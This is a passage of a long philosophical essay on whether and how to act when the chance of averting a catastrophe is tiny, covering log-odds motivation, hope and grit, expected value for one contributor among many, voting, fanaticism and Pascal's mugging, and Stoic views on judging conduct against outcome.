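Small improvements can add up, even if someone who raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% may feel that she has achieved nothing. If ten people each add one bit, which doubles the odds, the odds go from 1:999 to 1,024:999, or a 51% chance of survival. The first bit adds only a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds nearly 17, but reaching 51% takes all ten. Yudkowsky warns his readers not to expect this, because he thinks they will probably find a few bits, get more bad news and then die.

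Bits can also help people who disagree about how bad things are. An optimist who puts survival at 50% and a pessimist who puts it at 0.1% would disagree widely about how many percentage points a project adds, but they might agree that it doubles the odds.

One reader objected that counting bits removes the reason to prefer efforts that help when survival could go either way. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the situation is bleak, with a 0.1% chance of survival, and a 10% chance that it is much better than it looks, with a 50% chance of survival. A stronger beam would add two bits only in the bleak case, while a better rocket would add one bit only in the hopeful case.

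| | Average gain in bits | Average gain in chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger beam | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 points |
| Better rocket | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 16.7 = 1.67 points |

She should choose the rocket because it adds about six times as much as the beam does to the chance that everyone lives, even though the beam is 18 times as good by average bits.

The mistake comes from averaging bits over different situations. Her overall chance of survival is 5.09%. The rocket raises it to 6.76%, and the beam only to 5.36%. Log odds rise whenever the probability does, so calculating them from her overall chance would also favour the rocket.

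Averaging bits can even make it seem better not to know the facts. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and a free test would tell her which. Her overall chance is 0.55% whether or not she takes the test, because the test has no effect on the comet. But the average of the two log odds she could have after the test corresponds to a chance of about 0.32%. If she wanted to maximize her average bits, she would therefore refuse the test. This is a strange result for a measure that Yudkowsky recommends to people who want to face reality.

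In the discussion that followed, the reply was that log odds are meant to motivate. In the long run you still want the highest chance of survival, but while that chance is tiny, adding bits of log odds gives you something to work for each day. A programmer does something similar when training a computer to play a long game. At first the computer will almost never finish the game by luck, so she rewards it for smaller achievements such as picking up a key.

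Yudkowsky's account of his own work fits this reply. He worked hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because effort seemed to matter more then. He eased off when the outlook got worse. If he had cared only about bits, he would have had no reason to treat these periods differently.

### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish agrees with Yudkowsky's strategy but objects to the slogan "dying with dignity". To him, the phrase suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and he finds it depressing. He says a leading researcher told him that hearing Yudkowsky dismiss every plan had hurt their motivation too.

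He takes his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a draw that could still win the game for a player who is behind. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards from the 40 left in her deck. She should stop trying to limit the damage and prepare to use either one, which gives her a 5% chance of winning.

The nothing-to-lose argument works in this game because the rules make its premises true. The player knows which cards could save her, a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one, and her gamble can't hurt anyone outside the game. An engineer trying to deflect a comet can't assume that any of these premises hold.

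Ladish knows that life is more complicated than a card game, and he tells people who have no outs to look for some, not to assume that an unlikely scheme will work. But he expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. People can do this without assuming that the others will go right. If survival depends on all five of the laser's conditions, and each has a 20% chance, raising one of them to 40% doubles the chance of survival, from 0.032% to 0.064%. If five people each did this for a different condition, the chance would rise to about 1%.

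Several readers of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that people don't know their real outs. They may be wrong about the ones they have found, and they may have missed many more. Suppose the card player has overlooked six other cards that would save her if she defended herself this turn. By betting everything on the two she knows about, she gives up a 15% chance for a 5% one. One reader added that following the slogan means trying your best out without asking whether it is good enough. You might accept a lot of suffering to raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, but not by 0.02.

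Ladish replied that outs are hard to find, but that raising the log odds is just as hard, and that people without a path to victory will probably lose. He admitted that he knew of no outs, but he was working on things that one might require and hoping that someone else would find one. This is sensible, though it sounds more like preparing for unexpected luck than pursuing a specific out.

Another reader worried that a hundred people without a shared leader, all playing to their outs, might work against each other even if every plan was good. If one team pushes the comet to the left and another pushes it equally hard to the right, it will stay on course, although either team could have saved everyone alone. Ladish's answer was mostly about dangerous plans. He pointed to Yudkowsky's warnings and said that too few people were trying to make good plans, which he thought was a bigger problem than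 dangerous ones. When someone replied that a few dangerous plans are enough to do great damage, he accepted the concern but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. This is not very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people. His answer also doesn't address the problem of good plans that conflict, which requires teams to talk to each other before they act.

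Ladish was confident only that "dying with dignity" was a bad slogan for him. One reader, who felt that a period of mourning and acceptance in 2017 had been important for him, suggested using both ideas. He didn't want to feel that mourning and acceptance while doing his daily work, and he thought many people would work better if they looked for "outs", or ways the catastrophe could still be averted.

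### Pettit on hope

Under the nothing-to-lose argument, the engineer should ignore the futures in which her plan fails. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a different reason for acting as if success were likely. In *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004), he says that people who think they will probably fail can lose heart, which makes success even less likely.

Pettit starts with an example of caution. If a builder agrees to renovate your house for $100,000, the usual advice is to plan as though it will cost about $110,000. You can do this and still believe the builder will keep to the price. You use the higher figure because running out of money would be so bad, and you stick to it even if a fall in the price of materials makes you more optimistic one morning.

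In a weak sense, you hope for something if you want it and think it is possible but not certain. Pettit describes a stronger kind of hope, which works like the builder's extra $10,000. You act as if the thing you want will happen, or has a good chance of happening, whether or not you believe it. This protects you from despair and stops your effort from rising and falling with each piece of news. He argues that it isn't self-deception, because you can openly admit what you are doing and why.

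Pettit's example is a project with a 10% chance of success. Many people find such odds depressing, which may lower the chance further, but hope lets them "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". Suppose the rocket now has a 10% chance of working if its team is careful and energetic, but only 4% if the team is too dejected to check its calculations. Hope that keeps the team working well then adds 6 percentage points. Pettit thinks hope can also help with things nobody can control. A doctor who can't affect the comet may still treat her patients better if she doesn't spend every day expecting it to hit.

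Yudkowsky's objections apply to this kind of hope if it affects which plan people choose. An engineer who acts in every way as if the laser will work will take money from the rocket, just as she would if she believed it. She can also adopt five hopeful assumptions as easily as five false beliefs. Pettit even allows a hopeful person to refuse to hear a full account of the evidence, which could be disastrous if that account showed that the beam was too weak.

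Hope is defensible despite the objections to it if people choose a plan by its true odds and rely on hope only to carry it out. For example, a team choosing between a rocket with a 10% chance of success and a laser with a 1% chance can pick the rocket for its better odds, then work like people who expect to succeed. They shouldn't use the same hope to decide whether to test a valve or cancel the backup launch.

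### Morton and Paul on grit

The philosophers Morton and Paul (2019) argue in *Grit* that people often give up because setbacks convince them that more effort won't work. They see grit as partly a way of responding to evidence, as well as the willpower to resist temptation. They ask how a person with grit can keep going without deceiving herself.

They answer that rational people can differ in how much evidence they need before changing their minds, and that someone committed to a goal may reasonably need more than an impartial observer would. A student still choosing between English and physics might rule out English after one terrible grade. Once she has chosen physics, one bad exam shouldn't be enough to make her quit. If she changed course whenever another subject looked more promising, she would never finish anything difficult.

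She still has to take the exam seriously. Morton and Paul say she should use it to improve how she studies, and keep it in mind in case more bad results follow. If they do, she should at some point sharply lower her estimate of her chances. Committing to a goal also doesn't entitle her to reinterpret evidence she already had. In their example, an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes, despite many attempts, decides to become a world-class runner, and the decision doesn't make success any more believable.

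The rocket team can use this account to respond to failed tests. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that their engine design is sound. A sound design fails half of its early tests, and a bad one fails 80%. One failure lowers the chance that the design is sound to about 6.5%, and five in a row lower it to about 1%. With figures this exact, the team has little excuse for staying at 10% after the first failure. But they may not know how often a sound design fails. Reasonable people could then disagree about what one failure shows, though five would be much harder to explain away.

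Pettit's hopeful person believes that she will probably fail but acts as if she will probably succeed. Morton and Paul say she keeps "two sets of books", and they think it is better to have one estimate of your chances. They compare her to someone who thinks a ladder is broken but climbs it anyway, having decided to accept that it is sound. They find hope easiest to justify when a person has no good alternative, as with a serious illness or an unjust prison sentence. Anyone who wants to survive the comet is in that position, so hope for survival seems reasonable even by their standard. But the engineer has an alternative to the laser, and hoping that the laser will work is a poor reason to keep building it.

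Yudkowsky's objections apply less to grit than to Pettit's hope, because evidence can still change the mind of a person with grit. But grit is less help than Pettit's hope to someone who begins with strong evidence that she will fail. If she has good reason to put the chance of survival at 0.1%, commitment doesn't entitle her to believe it is higher. She may not need to believe that, though. Catherine Rioux argues that you can seriously decide to do something difficult while only hoping that you will do it, without believing against the evidence that you will succeed.

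*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) criticises Morton and Paul for overlooking the importance of freedom. One of its objections is that they don't explain how a person's reasoning before she commits fits with her reasoning afterwards. Suppose an engineer joins the rocket team planning to leave if three tests fail. After the third failure, her commitment may make her want to see a fourth. She could write down the rule before she joins and ask someone outside the team to hold her to it. This would help protect her from giving up after one bad day and her colleagues from her stubbornness.

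Morton and Paul also think grit is unwise for some people. A student from a poor family who refuses to drop a course and then fails it may lose her funding and have to leave college, while a richer student could take it again. The poorer student should therefore pay closer attention to early signs of failure. A world with eight years left and enough money for one serious attempt is in a similar position, so the engineer should test the beam in the first year, while there is still time to build the rocket.

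## Is a very small chance of making a difference worth acting on?

A team trying to deflect a comet is small enough that each engineer could plausibly change the result. But most people facing a catastrophe are one contributor among thousands or millions, and each may suspect that their own contribution won't change the outcome. Suppose a drought is emptying the reservoir of a city with a million households. The taps will run dry before the rains come unless at least 600,000 households cut their water use, and one resident wonders whether to stop watering her garden.

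### One contributor among many

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended this kind of doubt in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), a paper about climate change. He considers driving a car that burns a lot of petrol on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. The climate will change whether or not he goes, and his drive alone could not change it, so he can't find a moral principle that clearly forbids the trip. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood after torrential rain. He still thinks that governments could reduce emissions and that citizens should press them to do it, so he isn't a fatalist about the climate.

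Shelly Kagan replied to arguments like this in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Usually a person doesn't know that her act will make no difference, only that it probably won't. Suppose every thousandth act of some kind triggers a harm of size 1,000, and she can't tell how many people have acted before her. Her act will most likely do nothing, but its expected harm is

(1/1,000) × 1,000 = 1

This is the same as if each act did 1 unit of harm for certain. If she would get only half a unit of pleasure from an act, she shouldn't do it.

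The woman in the drought can reason in the same way. Suppose she thinks the number of other households that will save water is equally likely to be anything from 550,000 to 650,000. Her own saving keeps the taps running only if exactly 599,999 others save, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. If each household would lose 1 unit from dry taps, the total loss would be a million units, so her saving has an expected benefit of about 10 units. If the garden is worth 4 units to her, she should let it die.

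Mark Budolfson objects that the chance can be far smaller than Kagan's reply suggests, because buffers often separate one person's actions from the harm. His main examples are about shopping. A supermarket that throws away some meat every week may never notice that one customer has stopped buying it, let alone pass the change on to a farm. The city's engineers might also have an emergency reserve that would keep the taps running even if only 500,000 households saved water. The woman expects at least 550,000 to save anyway, so her saving would have almost no chance of preventing the disaster.

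Budolfson's objection shows that we can't calculate one person's expected effect just by dividing the total harm by the number of people. But without a buffer, the effect can also be larger than that average. If the woman expected between 599,000 and 601,000 other households to save, her chance of being decisive would be about 1 in 2,000, and her saving would be worth 500 units. She needs to know how close the city is to the point where the taps run dry. The water she saves this summer may also be needed later, since it could still be in the reservoir if the winter is dry.

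Climate change may not have one threshold like this. If each extra tonne of carbon dioxide makes the world very slightly warmer, a Sunday drive does a tiny amount of damage rather than having a tiny chance of doing a lot. The philosopher John Nolt estimated in 2011 that the average American's lifetime emissions cause serious suffering or death for one or two people. He reached this figure by dividing the total expected harm among emitters, so it is an average and doesn't measure the harm from any particular drive.

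### Can you help without making a difference?

Julia Nefsky offers a different answer in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017). She discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which 10,000 men suffer from terrible thirst in a desert. Each of 10,000 people far away can pour a pint of water into a tank, which a driver will take to the men and share out equally. Together the pints will end the men's thirst, but one pint gives each man only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to feel.

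Kagan would say that some pint must make a man feel a little better, because otherwise all 10,000 pints together couldn't do so. Nefsky doubts that such a pint must exist, just as there may be no single grain that turns a few grains of sand into a heap. She argues that your act can help bring about a result if, when you act, the result might fail to happen partly because too few people act in that way. The men might stay thirsty because too few people donate water, so a pint can help even if no man would notice its absence.

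Nefsky's test is forward-looking, unlike the NESS condition. If the civil servant's part in the pandemic plan was redundant, it could still meet the NESS condition, but it would fail Nefsky's test because there was no danger of too few divisions finishing.

Nefsky explains why donating a pint isn't pointless, but not how much you should give up to do it. If you could give your pint to a dying child beside you instead, you surely would, and explaining why requires comparing what the pint would do in each place. In the drought, her answer and Kagan's usually agree. If the city might run dry because too few households save water, there is usually some chance that one more household saving would be enough to prevent that.

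### What is one vote worth?

Elections are a good place to study small chances, because everyone knows the threshold and statisticians have a lot of data. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. A candidate wins by collecting electoral votes, most of which go to the winner of each state, so they multiplied two probabilities:

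P(your vote decides) = P(your state is necessary for a win) × P(your state is tied, if it is necessary)

Suppose there is a 2% chance that your state will be necessary. It has 2 million other voters, and your candidate's share of their votes is equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%. That is a range of 200,000 votes, so the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 200,000, and the chance that your vote decides the presidency is

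0.02 × (1/200,000) = 1 in 10 million

This matches what Gelman and colleagues found for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, using state forecasts made a week before the election. The national average was 1 in 60 million. No single vote has ever decided a presidential election, but Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) had argued in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* that forecasting models can give useful estimates for events this rare.

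Some models give a much smaller chance of casting the deciding vote. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that they are wrong about elections that aren't foregone conclusions. For an election with a single count, his argument assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. Suppose there are a million voters and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. If the peak is on the favourite's side, the forecast falls steadily from there, so a tie is at least as likely as any particular result in which the underdog wins. There are about 500,000 such results, with a combined probability of 10%, so the chance of a tie is at least 0.1/500,000, or 1 in 5 million.

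Ord points out that as the number of voters grows, each voter's chance of deciding the election shrinks roughly in proportion, but more people benefit from a better government. Suppose electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. For a voter with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the expected benefit to herself is a thousandth of a cent, too little to justify walking to the polling station, but the expected benefit to everyone is $3,000.

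A vote can also affect the chance of a catastrophe. If electing one candidate instead of the other would lower the chance of a war that kills a billion people by 1 percentage point, a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election saves one life on average. The 1-point estimate is the weak part of this calculation, because voters often disagree about which candidate makes war less likely. If you are 60% sure you have picked the right one, and the other would be better by the same amount if you are wrong, your vote saves a fifth of a life on average.

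### Wanting to have achieved something

Many people would still rather save one person for certain than take a 1% chance of saving 200, although the gamble saves two people on average. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* begins with a similar choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the desire to make a difference* that a person can be cautious about how much good she does or about how the world turns out. These two kinds of caution can lead to opposite choices, so saving one person for certain, which looks like the cautious choice, may be cautious in only one sense.

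Suppose a health officer can pay either for an operation that will certainly save one patient or for vaccines for a village of 200. A disease has a 1% chance of reaching the village, and without the vaccines it would kill everyone there.

| | Disease comes (1%) | Disease stays away (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives she saves with the operation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives she saves with the vaccines | 200 | 0 | 2 |
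| Deaths if she pays for the operation | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| Deaths if she pays for the vaccines | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If she is afraid of achieving nothing, she will choose the operation, because the vaccines have a 99% chance of being useless. But the vaccines look like a gamble only if she thinks about her own achievement. The operation leaves a 1% chance that 200 people will die, so she will choose the vaccines if she is afraid of a terrible outcome.

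Being cautious about the world doesn't always mean choosing the gamble. Suppose the disease is certain to come but the vaccines have only a 1% chance of working. The operation then leaves 200 people dead for certain, while the vaccines have a 99% chance of leaving 201 dead and a 1% chance of leaving one dead. Someone who strongly dislikes risk could choose the operation for either reason. But if two acts differ only in how likely they make a war, anyone who prefers peace should choose the one that makes war less likely, however cautious she is.

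Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to argue that wanting to avoid the risk of achieving nothing can conflict with wanting the world to be better. If you do nothing, the world will have a value of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Act A would make these values 20 and 10. Act B would make them 10 and 21 (the paper writes 21 as 20 plus a small amount). B is better for the world, because both acts give an even chance of a world worth 10, but the other outcome is worth 21 under B and 20 under A. Yet someone who wanted to be sure of making a difference could choose A, because it adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B adds 21 if it lands tails and nothing if it lands heads.

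The same attitude can leave a group worse off. In another example from the paper, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does minor harm, say as bad as losing a tenth of a life. A risky project saves either four lives or none. If both men choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Each man would rather not risk saving nobody, so both choose the safe project, and together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain.

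Larger groups can lose much more by playing safe. Suppose 10,000 people each choose between saving one person and a 1% chance of saving 200, and the gambles are independent. If they all play safe, they save 10,000 people. If they all gamble, they save about 20,000, and the chance that they save fewer than 10,000 is less than one in a million, even though nearly all of them will save nobody themselves. However, if all the gambles depend on the same uncertain fact, such as whether a vaccine works at all, there is a 99% chance that the whole group saves nobody, no matter how many people gamble.

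People might defend playing safe as a way to give their own lives meaning. If you pay for malaria nets, you can probably look back on children who survived because of you, while years of work against nuclear war may change nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this understandable but think it fits poorly with the wish to help others. They imagine Jon, who can join a rescue after a landslide. In a mild landslide he would save two people and one would die, while in a severe one he would save six and fourteen would die. If he wants to make a big difference, he has a reason to hope for the severe landslide. Someone who turns down the vaccines for the sake of a meaningful life should admit that she isn't doing it for the villagers, though this doesn't show that wanting such a life is wrong.

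### Fanaticism

Expected value can also give absurd advice when the stakes are extremely large. Greaves and colleagues describe Evie, who could give $1,000 to a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good. Or she could spend it on preventing human extinction, with perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of making the difference. Suppose avoiding extinction would allow 10^30 people to live. Then her $1,000 is worth a million lives on average:

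10^−24 × 10^30 = 10^6

If it would allow only 10^20 people to live, her $1,000 would be worth a ten-thousandth of a life. So her choice depends on guesses about the distant future that she can hardly check.

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that, however good a guaranteed benefit is, a tiny chance of something sufficiently better is worth more. The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal, who argued that the chance of an infinite reward made it wise to believe in God. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet in return for an enormous reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but the mugger can promise a reward so large that the expected value favours paying. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour invents a new mugger who uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential to rob a descendant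 of Pascal.

There are several ways to avoid paying, and each has a cost.

One response is to limit how valuable an outcome can be. Suppose a future with n billion happy lives has a value of n/(n + 10), which gets closer to 1 as n rises but never reaches it. The mugger's promise can then never be worth more than 1, and a minute chance of it is worth almost nothing. But this seems much too timid. A future with 990 billion happy lives already has a value of 0.99, so someone with these values would prefer a guarantee of it to a 98% chance of a future with a trillion times as many, because that chance is worth less than 0.98.

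Another option is to ignore chances below some level, as the philosopher Bradley Monton recommends. Any exact level is arbitrary, and the rule can have bad results when a whole group follows it. Suppose a catastrophe is certain if nobody acts, but 10 million people could each cut its chance by 1 in 10 million, and so prevent it together. If each ignored chances below 1 in a million, none would act and the catastrophe would happen. It is also unclear which chance to ignore. The diplomat's talks change the chance of war by only 7 in a million, but war itself is likely, so a rule for ignoring unlikely outcomes wouldn't apply. She would need a rule for ignoring small chances of making a difference, and Greaves and colleagues say that such rules lead to much the same problems as being afraid of achieving nothing.

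A third option is to become more sceptical as the claimed stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that very few people can control the fate of enormous numbers of others. If someone claims to control the fate of N people, you might start by giving the claim a probability of about 1 in N, which cancels out the size of the stakes. This works well against muggers. But a person who really did control the fate of 10^30 people might never find enough evidence to believe it, even with the controls in front of her.

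Finally, one can accept fanaticism, as the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson does. Then you have to pay some muggers, and wild possibilities could override every ordinary reason to help people. But it is surprisingly hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas discuss a series of trades in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving ten times as many instead. You would probably accept, and keep accepting if each new trade left you with 99% of your previous chance and multiplied the number of people by ten again. After 2,000 trades, you have about 2 chances in a billion of saving an unimaginable number of people. If that is worse than saving 1,000 people for certain, either one of the trades was a mistake or a long series of improvements can make things worse.

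Nobody has an answer to this puzzle that most philosophers accept, but few practical decisions depend on it. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of airline pilots, who practise for emergencies they will probably never face. An engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and skipping one briefing would raise the risk by much less than that, but people admire pilots who prepare. The pilots' chances of making a difference are tiny, but those chances are based on evidence, and the stakes are a few hundred lives rather than 10^30.

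### A high risk does not make your influence high

Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, disagrees both with people who dismiss work on the dangers of AI as a Pascal's mugging and with people who reply that it can't be one because the risk is high. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. His answer is wrong because what matters is the chance that paying him would change the result.

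One reader defended the people Thornley criticises, saying they are often talking about what governments should do. The reader argued that if the risk is high and a government could greatly reduce it, asking the government to act is not a case of Pascal's mugging. Thornley agreed, but said he had mostly heard the argument used in reply to individuals wondering whether to work on the problem themselves.

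Thornley does think that an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough. His reason is that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence someone who influences someone who does. He doesn't give a figure. If there were four links in the chain, and each had a 1% chance of passing on your argument successfully, you would have a 1 in 100 million chance of persuading a leader. Suppose the leader then had a 1% chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people. Your attempt would save 0.8 of a life on average:

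(1/100,000,000) × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 0.8

That would be an excellent use of an afternoon, and it doesn't rely on astronomical stakes. But all five of the 1% figures are guesses. If each were 0.1%, the attempt would save, on average, less than a hundred-thousandth of a life. So Thornley is right about which probability to estimate, but you can't infer much about its size from being four acquaintances away from a president.

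Another reader added that many small actions can add up to a large change in the risk. If it would be foolish for everyone to refuse to act, then an argument for each person refusing because her own chance is tiny must be flawed. This is a good reply if enough people are available and their efforts do add up, but it does not apply to someone whose act would have almost no effect however many others joined in.

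### If other people will probably choose as you do

A person who decides to save water or to vote may expect people like her to decide the same. She may then feel that more depends on her choice than the water for one garden or a single vote.

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), Quattrone and Tversky tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good result but don't cause it. In their first experiment, 38 students held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. The psychologists told some of them that people who live long can stand the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the reverse. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told went with a long life, although holding an arm in cold water doesn't make the heart healthier.

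In the second experiment, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, 315 students imagined supporting one of two parties in an invented country. Each party had 4 million supporters, and there were 4 million independents. Some students read that the independents would decide the election, because both parties' supporters would turn out at the same rate. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout among its supporters would win. A student in the second group could treat her decision to vote as a good sign for her party. As the psychologists had predicted, more students in that group said they would vote, although one vote had the same causal effect in both versions.

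Wikisum objects that people may not do in a real election what they say they would do in an imaginary one. The experiment also can't show whether the students were making a mistake. Quattrone and Tversky called the effect the "voter's illusion", but some decision theorists would say the students had a good reason.

These theorists recommend the act that would be the best news, meaning the one for which good results are most likely given that you choose it. Others count only what the act would cause. The two groups disagree about Newcomb's problem, and they can disagree about the drought too. Suppose the woman expects only 400,000 to 500,000 other households to save, too few for her own saving to keep the taps running. But she also thinks that her deciding to save would be a sign that another 200,000 households would too. On the first view she should save, because she could then expect the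 city to have enough water. On the second she should enjoy her garden, because the other households can't see what she has decided and her choice won't change what they do.

The second view seems right here, for the same reason that throwing away your sandbags doesn't protect you from floods. The first view is more tempting when two people are so alike that they are certain to reason identically and make the same choice, but a million households are not that alike. The philosopher Ellery Eells also argued that a person usually knows her own inclinations before she acts. If the woman already knows that she is worried about the drought, she can use that to estimate how many similar people will save, and she will learn little more from her final decision.

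Counting other people's similar choices often wouldn't change what she should do. Suppose she again expects between 550,000 and 650,000 others to save, and her decision is a sign that 1,000 more will. That would cut the chance of dry taps by about 1 percentage point, which is worth 10,000 units instead of 10. But if she counts the water those households save, she should also count the 1,000 gardens they lose, which are worth 4,000 units. The benefit is still two and a half times the loss, just as it was for her garden alone.

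She can still influence some of those households in the ordinary way. If she persuades three neighbours to stop watering, by talking to them and letting them see her brown lawn, she causes their savings as well as her own, and the expected benefit rises from 10 units to about 40.

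## Should you judge yourself by your conduct or by the outcome?

The woman in the drought could let her garden die, talk three neighbours into doing the same, and still see the taps run dry. Or she could water her lawn all summer while other households saved enough without her. If she judges herself by the outcome, she failed in the first case and succeeded in the second, which seems backwards. Under a conduct standard, she would judge herself by how well she chose and tried, whatever the result.

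The outcome is an especially poor measure for someone with little influence. Judged by the outcome, the civil servant would fail in 75 of 1,000 futures if she stayed with the buses and in 74 if she joined the pandemic team, even though joining was clearly the better choice.

### The Stoic archer

The best-known defence of a conduct standard comes from the Stoics. In Cicero's *De Finibus* ("On Ends"), the Roman politician Cato the Younger explains their view with the example of a man aiming a spear or an arrow at a target. According to Cato, the man's ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight. Hitting the target is "to be selected but not sought", in the translation that Sellars quotes in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*. So the archer has a reason to aim at the target, but he still achieves his end if a gust of wind blows his arrow off course. Cato says that we should judge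 virtuous acts to be right from the moment they begin, and not by whether they succeed.

This depends on the Stoic belief that virtue is the only good. The Stoics called health, wealth and everything else "indifferent", meaning that it makes no difference to whether a life is happy. Cato gives a short argument for this:

1. Whatever is good is praiseworthy.
2. Whatever is praiseworthy is morally honourable.
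3. So whatever is good is morally honourable.

The first premise is hard to believe, because a good night's sleep is good for you but you don't deserve praise for it. Cato replies that anything good is desirable, anything desirable is pleasing, and anything pleasing is esteemed and therefore praiseworthy. But people can esteem sleep, in the sense of valuing it, without thinking anyone deserves praise for it.

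He also argues that a brave man must believe that pain and death are not evils, because a brave man despises whatever might happen to him and nobody can despise what he thinks is evil. But a firefighter who thinks it would be terrible to burn to death, and goes into the building anyway, is surely brave too.

The Stoics still thought it matters what we choose. Cato says that if everything except virtue were completely indifferent, wisdom would have no function, so the Stoics gave health a kind of value that makes it worth choosing over disease. But they denied that health is good. On their view, a plague that killed a billion people would not be bad for any of its victims. Most people who fear a catastrophe think it would be very bad for its victims, so they can't accept the Stoic premise.

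Aristotle's view partly supports judging yourself by your conduct. *Of Archery and Virtue* (Klein, 2014) describes how he separated the function of a skill from its end. The end of medicine is health, but its function is only to promote health as far as possible, so a doctor can treat even a dying patient properly. Aristotle thought we praise and blame people for what they decide, since they can't control the result. But he also thought a virtuous act that succeeds is more worth choosing than a good intention alone.

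A doctor who loses a patient despite doing everything right can say both that she is not to blame and that something terrible has happened. This is a weaker comfort than the Stoics offered. The Roman Stoic Seneca wrote that someone with a good conscience would never regret what he had done, whatever fortune did to him. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that great misfortune could spoil even a virtuous person's happiness.

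### Is it absurd to value aiming above hitting?

Ancient critics thought the Stoic archer made no sense. In *On Common Conceptions*, Plutarch, a Greek writer of the first and second centuries AD, argues that someone would seem to be talking in riddles if he said that an archer does everything in his power for the sake of doing everything in his power, and not to hit the target. Plutarch also found it odd that Stoics paid doctors when they were ill, if they really thought health was indifferent.

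The objection probably goes back to Carneades, who also attacked the Stoics over fate. He argued that every skill is concerned with something outside itself, as medicine is with health and navigation with steering a ship. The Stoics said that virtue is the skill of living, so by his argument virtue too should have an external aim. According to Klein, this was meant to trap them. If they admitted that the things virtue aims at are valuable in themselves, they would have to either count those things as part of happiness or accept that life has two ultimate ends, and either admission would ruin their theory.

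Real archers seem to agree with Carneades. White (1990), in *Stoic values*, points out that they wait for gusts of wind to pass, which would be strange if they cared only about their form. He also implies that a golfer whose ball was blown into a pond wouldn't accept that only his swing mattered.

The Stoics replied that some skills have no external aim. Cato says that wisdom is like dancing or acting rather than medicine or navigation, because its aim is the performance itself. Klein thinks that the Stoics never meant to compare virtue with ordinary archery, and that Cicero's strange archer, who wants only to aim well, was their answer to Carneades. They preferred to compare virtue with games. A golfer has to try to get the ball into the hole, but a ball in a hole has no value. The game is worth playing for the skill and perseverance it takes to get the ball there.

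Epictetus applies this comparison to the trial of Socrates. He says Socrates was like a man playing ball, and the ball was prison, exile, poison, losing his wife and leaving his children orphans. Socrates played well, and it didn't matter what the ball was.

Plutarch's charge of absurdity therefore fails for some activities, because people do play games for the sake of playing well. But preventing a catastrophe is much more like medicine than like golf. We can admire Socrates for treating his own death as a ball in a game. It is harder to admire him for treating his children's loss of their father that way, and harder still to admire an official who treats a million patients as a chance to practise virtue. The patients would not agree that the point of her pandemic plan was to draft it well, because they need it to protect them.

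White finds a different answer in the Stoics. A wise person honours his parents because he sees that doing so fits the whole pattern of nature, which is good even if the act alone is indifferent, meaning neither good nor bad. Ordinary people can't see the pattern, so they follow rules that roughly match it. This explains why a Stoic would bother to choose between indifferent things. But the Stoics also thought that everything that happens belongs to the pattern, so a wise person would have to accept a catastrophe as part of it. Someone who doesn't believe that nature has such a rational order can't use this answer.

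### Irvine's tennis player

Modern writers have tried to keep the archer's peace of mind without the Stoic theory of value. In *A Guide to the Good Life*, William Irvine describes a tennis player who will be upset if her goal is to win and a better opponent beats her. He suggests an internal goal instead, playing to the best of her ability, which nobody else can make her fail at. He adds that playing her best also gives her the best chance of winning, so she loses little by changing her goal.

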